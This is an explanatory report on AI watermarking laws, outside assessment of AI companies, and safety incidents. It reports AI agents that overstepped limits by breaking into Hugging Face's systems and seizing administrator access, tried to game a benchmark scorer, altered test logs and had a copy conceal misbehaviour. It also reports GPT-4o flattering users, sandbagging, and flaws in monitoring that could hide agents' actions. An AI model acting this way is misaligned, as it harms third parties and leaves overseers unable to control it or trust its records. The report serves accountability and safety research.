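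In the progress report, Google describes SynthID Detector as a portal that "allows users" to upload content and scan it for watermarks, but access is narrower than that might suggest. According to EBU Spotlight, the portal is open to early testers and fact-checking journalists, while everyone else has to ask Gemini. ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search* reports that Google decided against a public portal and built detection into its Gemini products instead.

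Richardson and Kohli say people had used the Gemini feature 50 million times by May 2026, but that count doesn't measure how often Gemini was right. Google wrote in its announcement of the feature that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to respond. These two methods have very different error rates, so a person who reads "this looks AI-generated" needs to know whether Gemini found a watermark or judged the picture by its appearance.

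Google's claims about C2PA are easier to confirm. Google says that its Pixel 10 phone adds Content Credentials to photographs taken with its own camera app, and that its Nano Banana Pro image model attaches C2PA metadata. Anyone with the phone or access to the model can make a file and inspect its metadata.

### Legal duties to mark content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating or altering audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that machines can recognise it as AI-generated. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) attributes this transitional period to the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation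 that entered into force in July. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* reports that the law lets companies choose metadata, watermarks or another technique, and that regulators will take cost and the state of the technology into account. Spelling correction, basic photo editing, source code and communication purely between computer systems are exempt. Companies don't have to mark material from before 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and a company that doesn't follow it has to be able to show that its method meets the law.

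Whoever uses the system has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An ordinary reader would learn nothing from a machine-readable mark alone, so the two duties complement each other.

California's AI transparency rules took effect in the same week of August 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The firm describes Anthropic's new text watermark, which covers Claude models launched on or after 2 August, as a response to both the European and Californian rules. InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark applies on Claude's website, in its programming interface and on partners' cloud services, and doesn't encode the user's identity. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it was extending its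 provenance work to text in the EU.

### When there is no mark

Even with these laws, a file without a mark may come from an AI system. The model may not add marks, or the text may have been too short or too predictable to hold one. Someone may have removed the mark by cropping the picture or rewriting the paragraph. Indicator also reports that some websites claim to remove SynthID watermarks, so someone may have removed the mark deliberately.

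A detector may also miss an AI-generated file because it checks for a different company's mark. OpenAI's public checker recognises only signals from OpenAI's own tools, and when it finds none, it does not report the file as free of AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image generators have little incentive to adopt these standards.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are AI-generated and a detector can find a mark on 40% of those. If false positives are negligible, finding no mark on a picture lowers the probability that AI made it from 50% to about 38%. That is too small a change to justify telling readers that a photograph is real. A missing mark would be much stronger evidence if nearly all generators used durable marks, which is a good reason for companies to share a standard.

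Provenance does not establish whether content is true or harmless. A real photograph of a flood can mislead people if the caption gives the wrong city and year. Google is testing a tool called Backstory that checks how an image has previously appeared online, which addresses that problem better than a watermark could. An AI-generated chart can be accurate, and a label might make people distrust it without good reason.

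In other cases, AI-generated content harms people even when they know it is AI-generated. A watermark on a fake sexual image of a real person may help an investigator identify the tool that made it, but the image still humiliates the person it shows. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has addressed that harm separately by banning AI systems that generate such images without consent.

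## What outside assessors have been able to check

Anyone with an image and a detector can check for a watermark, but outsiders need the company's cooperation to check most other safety steps. "Independent assessment" can mean any of three jobs that outsiders have done for AI companies.

Suppose the company behind the imagined chatbot invites three people to assess its work. The first tests the model by holding 500 conversations of her own with it, and finds that it endorses a delusion in 3% of them, where the company had reported 1%. The second reviews the company's method by reading the 1,000 benchmark conversations, and points out that all of them are in English. The third, an auditor, compares what the company did with what it had promised. She finds in the dated records that the company ran its final test three weeks before release and changed the model afterwards.

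The tester could have worked for a year without learning about the date, and the auditor would never have noticed the 3%. So when a company writes that outsiders assessed its model, readers need to know whether they did testing or auditing.

OpenAI divides outside assessors' work into independent evaluations, reviews of its methodology, and probing by subject-matter experts. The evaluations and the probing both test its models. None of the three is an audit of whether OpenAI followed its own procedures.

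### Tests of a model

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model and some of the company's own test results. Several groups could also read the model's written reasoning. This helps them spot sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a sandbagging model may give the same answer as one that can't do the task.

In the expert probing, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers every request, including harmful ones, and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The specialists then scored how much the model would help a novice. This is much cheaper than watching real novices in a laboratory, but it measures what experts believe a novice would gain. They may overestimate how far a novice gets with written instructions, or forget which steps a novice can't manage alone.

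Outside tests are most useful when assessors get the model that the company releases. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI states that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. These assessors included the American and British government institutes for AI safety, Apollo Research, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Google DeepMind's outside testers had only an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro.

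In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI explains that a model's performance can also depend on the "harness", the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim their set-up is meant to test. Otherwise, two honest teams could test the same version of a model and disagree about what it can do.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the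 agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. The team had first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, and a team with less time might have stopped there and reported that the product was safe. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute led to stronger safeguards and quick fixes, and it also mentions joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

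OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models or both, and says that this compensation never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. Compensation that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor that hopes to test the next model still has a reason not to displease it.

The rules on publication probably matter more than the money. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Whatever an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such a check. But readers don't know whether OpenAI refused to approve other reports, or what the approved ones contained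 before the review.

### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. A rival has expertise and computing power that most outsiders lack, and it doesn't depend on the other company for fees.

Outside assessment also brings tests that the developer didn't write. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's argument that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". Anthropic's tests put models into difficult simulated situations, often over many turns, to provoke behaviour that ordinary testing with users would probably miss.

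VentureBeat reports that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well and OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than a Claude model. Anthropic had no commercial reason to favor o3, so that result is fairly credible, at least for the situations tested.

Rivals also have a conflict of interest when they assess each other. Each company knew the other would be writing about it, which gave both a reason to be polite, and both benefit if the public trusts AI companies. The companies tested only models, so the exercise couldn't show whether either had followed its own rules.

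### Why OpenAI chose a method review for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them, and OpenAI can't add filters to other people's copies. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make the models, OpenAI's researchers trained them further themselves. They tried to bring the models to the "High" level of biological or cyber capability in the company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and measured the result.

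OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its attempt to make a model dangerous, not to repeat it, saying that the experiments needed infrastructure and technical expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies. This is a sound argument, because an outside team with less of both would probably have produced a weaker model, and the reassuring result would have been little evidence about the worst case.

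Over several weeks, OpenAI shared the models' test responses and the details of its training method with outside assessors and collected their recommendations, some of which changed the final experiments. The company listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, so a reader can see what the assessors contributed. Google's account of the 50 experts it consulted on AlphaFold includes no comparable list.

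A method reviewer still depends on what the company chooses to show. If OpenAI's researchers had made a mistake that left the model weaker than it could have been, the reviewers could have caught it only if the material they received contained evidence of it. The argument about infrastructure also weakens once a company lets outsiders use its computers, as OpenAI has since begun to do.

### Whether outsiders "validate" Google's framework

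Google claims that outside scrutiny "validates" its adherence to its safety framework. Validating adherence would require an audit of Google's procedures. The auditor would check whether Google ran each test when the framework required it, whether it responded as prescribed when a model reached an alert threshold, and whether the right people approved the release.

According to Google DeepMind's frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers looked for problems in the model, and the company's own specialists judged how serious the findings were. The report doesn't describe anyone outside the company checking that judgement or examining the launch records.

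The testers' work supports Google's claim a little, since Google DeepMind published the testers' unwelcome finding about strategic deception. If the testers had found a dangerous ability that the company's own tests had missed, that would have cast doubt on those tests. Google could fairly say that the testers' work "corroborates some of our findings", but "validates" is a much stronger claim.

Google has two outside judgements of its procedures. One is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To earn it, a company has to show an outside auditor that it has policies for AI, people responsible for them, a way to assess risks, and a routine for correcting problems. The standard sets no maximum harm rate, so two companies could both hold the certificate while one's chatbot fails on 1% of conversations in a benchmark and the other's on 8%.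 A certificate covers only the products and activities in its stated scope, so a reader has to check the scope before applying the certificate to a particular model.

The other is a "mature" readiness rating, which Google reported for the AI work of its cloud business. An outside assessor judged how well prepared that business was to meet ISO/IEC 42001 and the governance part of NIST's framework. Both judgements are useful, because a company that keeps no record of who approved a model should do badly in either, and an auditor who samples such records might notice that somebody changed a model after its final test. But Google's frontier safety framework has its own thresholds and response rules, and an auditor can certify a management system without checking whether Gemini 3 Pro met them.

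### What outsiders can't see from outside

*Embedded* assessors work inside a company for weeks or months and use some of the same material as its staff. The case for embedding is easiest to see in a list of claims from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo argues that a developer should be able to make four claims with confidence before it continues to build frontier models:

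- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
- Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while staff were using it internally.
- Somebody would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

An outsider with access to the finished model can examine the claim about tests and red teaming. The other claims depend largely on training records, logs of internal use and the company's monitoring.

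Even with the logs, the claim about internal use is hard to establish. Suppose assessors read 30,000 randomly chosen records of staff using a model and find no attempt at subversion. By the same arithmetic as for a clean benchmark, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, which would mean 100 attempts a month if staff began a million sessions a month. The assessors would also first need good evidence that they could recognise an attempt.

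METR and Redwood Research tried out an embedded assessment at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the arrangement. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and worked on a device that never left the premises. The researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

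METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version was a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose anything it redacted.

The finding that the monitoring had vulnerabilities is convincing even with those restrictions, because OpenAI had good reason to dispute a false alarm and instead says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, however. They had assessed the system only as it stood up to 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

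### The promises of September and the agreements of November

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same level of access as its employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

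Ten days later OpenAI set out four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Security researchers often give software companies time in the same way, because an early announcement helps attackers. But the delay needs a fixed end, or a company could hold back bad news until after a launch.

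OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

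| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring still lacks an agreed scope |
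| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Goodfire's work looks the least like an assessment. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

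Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most informative account of the terms. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI pays for computing and lends devices and desks. It must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

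Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will then have a rough account of what Transluce couldn't examine, which ordinary system cards don't include.

### Who may speak, and what may appear

Much of the criticism is about OpenAI's control over Apollo's contact with staff. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

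The choice of interviewees can easily determine what an assessor learns. Suppose that three of the 60 people on a project know that a monitoring tool was off for two weeks. Assessors who interview ten people at random have a 43% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the ten, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the assessors can't tell what it is. Even an honest company might leave out all three, for example by picking the ten most senior people, none of whom ever looks at the tool.

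Apollo also can't publish something an employee mentioned unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about those two weeks, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal. Some rule like this is reasonable, since a casual remark may be wrong, but it works well only if the assessors have access to the logs.

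Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

The publication terms have improved over time. The 2025 contracts let OpenAI approve or refuse publication. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood could publish a summary but couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. Under the November agreements, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and both Transluce and Apollo can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

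Transluce still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take complaints. The committee is above OpenAI's managers, but the public will have to trust it to act on the findings.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics mostly accept that the four projects are useful, but complain that they fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. She argues that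 employees show assessors what the assessors have overlooked.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say in who assesses it, whom the assessors talk to and what they examine. It also notes that OpenAI, in a footnote, called the scope of METR's work "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had argued that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

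Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

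OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

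Both sides can be right, because the access is probably deeper than most outside assessors have had but clearly isn't what Altman promised. The best evidence that it isn't what he promised is Transluce's description of its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had just negotiated the agreement and had little reason to belittle it.

Apollo Research seems less positive about its pilot with OpenAI than it was at the start. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said it was excited to announce a project that would cover training, tests and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive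 finding.

EconoTimes is a small outlet and the disagreement is recent, so the details could change. Apollo can at least voice the complaint, because it had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### The cases on the scale of assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues help compare these arrangements. At level 1, assessors still depend heavily on the company's word. At level 2, they have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4, which aren't feasible yet, would require even less trust in the company.

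The table classifies the cases by those descriptions. The classifications are rough, because an assessor can have level 2 access to one system without examining the rest of the company.

| Case | Sort of work | Rough level | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro | Model test | 1 | Earlier version; no check of the launch decision |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Model and product test | 1 | One product |
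| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange | Model test | 1 | No view of either company's procedures |
| Review of gpt-oss | Method review | 1 | OpenAI ran the experiments and supplied the evidence |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring | Test of a safeguard | 1, with some level 2 access | One system; fixes not verified |
| Apollo's pilot | Model test and method review | 1, with some level 2 access | OpenAI agrees the scope and selects the staff |
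| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Audit of procedures | Off the scale | No safety requirement for a particular model |

Outside assessors have audited very little. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four pilots at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, would come closest to such a check. It is due to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results are used in decisions about releasing a model.

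Brundage and colleagues think that audits should also cover a company's governance, its information security and the models it uses only internally, and that auditors should be free to set their own criteria. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, so a finding about the chatbot's release version would expire on the day the company altered the model.

The paper's many authors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get some of the work if companies followed the paper's advice. That is a reason to examine its recommendations closely, but its basic comparison with financial audits and security testing is persuasive. Companies already allow both, and have found ways to protect confidential information while doing so.

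### Independence, expertise and secrets

OpenAI's restrictions can protect proprietary information as well as spare the company embarrassment. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take such information to its rivals. An assessor who has read one company's training code still knows it when starting the next job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements, and that auditors should observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

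Testing models outside the company also has risks. Outside cyber tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) reported two such cases in which models acted beyond the boundaries the testing partners had intended. This strengthens the case for testing such models on the developer's premises, but that makes the tester more dependent on the developer.

Expertise and independence are also hard to combine because so few people know enough about frontier models. In 2025, Apollo worked with OpenAI to develop and test OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience makes Apollo one of the organisations best qualified to assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, but Apollo may then be judging methods it helped to develop. An organisation with no such history would be more independent but might miss more. Using several assessors with different histories, and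 publishing their ties to the company, is probably better than looking for one with perfect expertise and independence.

Restrictions on access weaken a report that assessors found no problems much more than a report that they found some. The holes that METR and Redwood found were real, however little of OpenAI they had seen. But if Apollo sees one part of one model's training and finds no subversion, a reader learns almost nothing about the other parts. When publication is restricted, the assessors may know the truth, but readers have to take their word for it.

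Companies could make a clean result believable by letting assessors choose at random which training runs, logs and employees to examine. They could still protect many of their secrets by keeping the right to redact what the assessors publish. Some of the employees chosen might say nothing useful, but the company would not have picked them for that reason.

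## What incidents reveal about reported safeguards

Outside assessors see what a company agrees to show them. After a public failure, the company has to explain something it didn't choose to talk about, and it may publish records it would otherwise have kept private. Incidents therefore let outsiders compare a company's claims about its safeguards with how they worked in practice.

### The update that tried too hard to please

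On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

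OpenAI had made hardly any claims that an outsider could have checked. Its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. But it describes its safety tests in system cards for big launches, and it expected this update to be subtle. It later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in the release notes.

OpenAI investigated the failure and reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had gone through its usual review. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released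 the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check because the trial and the model's training both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on these ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore trained the model to win some of the same approval that the trial measured, so a model that had learned to flatter people could do well in the trial by flattering them.

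Monitoring after the launch worked better, and by Sunday 27 April feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the older model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to explain the known limitations of small updates. Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, but they can't tell whether a tester's unease has delayed a launch since.

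OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its own testers. The account suggests that OpenAI carried out its review much as it described and that the review would have missed this problem no matter how carefully staff followed it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, reported that the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find security flaws but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

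The card's claim about Sol working alone may well have been accurate, but it didn't cover what Sol could do with several hundred collaborators, or what OpenAI's unreleased models could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on Sol. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, but it repeated a technique that another agent had already worked out, and its attempts to get further failed.

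There had been public hints of trouble. The card also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. On 26 June METR (2026) had published an assessment of Sol, for which OpenAI shared some of its internal incidents. In some, a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that traditional pre-release testing can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

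OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It ran the benchmark in an isolated environment and switched off the safeguards that customers get, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and coordinated an attack that about 700 joined.

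OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour for weeks. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
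| 5 July | After a crash, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | Staff took the service offline, blocked the flaw and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

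The monitoring had worked at least twice before the breach, but the response was inadequate both times. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with these missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

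OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the shared service from its test environment. It also isolated its tests more strictly and began to monitor models' written reasoning much more widely. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June if the monitor rates such an alert as severe.

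The company's claims about how well its safeguards would have worked are harder to assess. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but engineers who have studied an attack can usually build something that catches it. A better test would use attacks they had never seen, and would count the false alarms too. (In their separate pilot, METR and Redwood Research found several holes in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.)

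OpenAI also reran the benchmark with the instructions and software it gives customers. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by more than 99%. This is encouraging for customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had none of that protection.

### Two reports on one attack

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Their report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026), but it covers a much shorter period. OpenAI set that period, and almost all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

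The reports differ on the agents' goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

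This disagreement affects what companies should do. If the agents were trying to get the answers, companies should guard the answers better. If they were trying to deceive a scorer, hiding the answers would have done little, and companies also need to stop agents from studying the scorer or interfering with it.

Both reports agree that the benchmark contributed to the break-in. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Broken questions normally just make a benchmark's score misleading, but Wijk and colleagues explain that here, agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board.

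The most worrying difference is over whether models succeeded in altering records of their tests. OpenAI writes that the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These alterations were small experiments, and the steps that led to them were still visible. The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI's may refer mainly to training. But outsiders rely on such records to confirm that a company ran a test as described, and here the models under test had changed some of them.

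Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the weaknesses of their own work:

- They had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running on Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some of them had lied.
- OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators say that, except where they note it, no redaction removed information important to their conclusions.
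- They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their remit didn't include checking it, assessing how well the safeguards worked, or examining what happened after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. The public depends on OpenAI's account of that episode and of the warnings in May, though OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

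Even so, the two reports gave outsiders information that system cards don't normally contain. OpenAI had trained an internal model to be highly persistent. During training, the model increasingly cheated and probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and was sometimes rewarded for it. Companies write system cards for models they release, so there may be no card for a model that only staff use, like the one that harmed another company in July.

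### When the test does the harm

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its safeguards, because with them on it might have underestimated what someone who stole the model could do with it. But switching them off means that staff are running the least restrained version of a model while they are still finding out how dangerous it is. The isolation around the test then has to prevent any harm that the safeguards would otherwise have prevented.

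Isolation can also fail when the model isn't trying to escape. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told some of them that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a fictional target. A setup error had left them connected, and the target happened to share its name with a real website. A model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Better training would probably not have prevented this, since the model was doing what the testers had asked. Someone needed to check the connection and the name before the test began.

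Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The breaches help to explain why Anthropic later suspended many of its tests with internet access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though most were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

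When a company reports that it tested a model more thoroughly than any earlier one, readers should also ask what the model could access during the tests. A dangerous-capability test may prevent far more harm than it causes, but the harm to the people whose website was attacked should still be counted.

### Grok's images

In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok became notorious for generating sexualised images, some of them of minors, which earned xAI an F for current harms. The images themselves were evidence of the failure, so establishing it did not require 1,300 transcripts.

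The images don't show which safeguard failed, however. xAI might never have tested such requests, might have tested them and accepted the result, or might have had a filter that didn't work. Each case has a different remedy, and an investigator would need the company's test records and launch decisions to determine which one occurred.

The case also exposes a weakness in measuring safety by users' satisfaction. The person who asked for the image may have been happy with it, but the person it showed had no way to rate it. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o missed sycophancy, and a similar trial would miss this harm for much the same reason.

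### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a clear reason to test for this after the events of July.

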